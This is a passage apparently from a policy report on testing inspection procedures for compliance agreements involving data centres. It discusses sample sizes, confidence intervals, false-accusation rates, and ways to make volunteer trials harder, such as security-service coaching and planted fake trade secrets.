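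A few dozen trials would not be enough to establish how strongly a discrepancy indicates a violation. If inspectors found a discrepancy at 12 of 20 violating sites and 4 of 20 compliant ones, the measured rates would be 60 and 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 36 to 81 per cent and from 6 to 44 per cent. The discrepancy might be strong evidence or no evidence at all. With 100 sites of each kind and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to about 50 to 70 per cent and 13 to 29 per cent. One discrepancy would then raise a 5 per cent prior probability of a violation to about 8 per cent at the least favourable ends of both intervals, and to about 22 per cent at the most favourable.

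Smaller error rates take more trials to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a procedure falsely accuses fewer than 1 per cent of honest parties, the inspectors would need about 300 trials of honest parties with no false accusations. They could run many of these cheaply by testing individual teams or jobs instead of whole data centres, provided the teams did not share a cover story.

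Because volunteers are under less pressure than employees involved in a real violation, the measured detection rate would probably be higher than the rate in real inspections. A later round between allied countries could make the test harder by letting the host government's security service coach the staff. The referee could also give every site a made-up trade secret and ask the inspectors afterwards to describe it. If many inspectors could, the agreed questions would be too broad.
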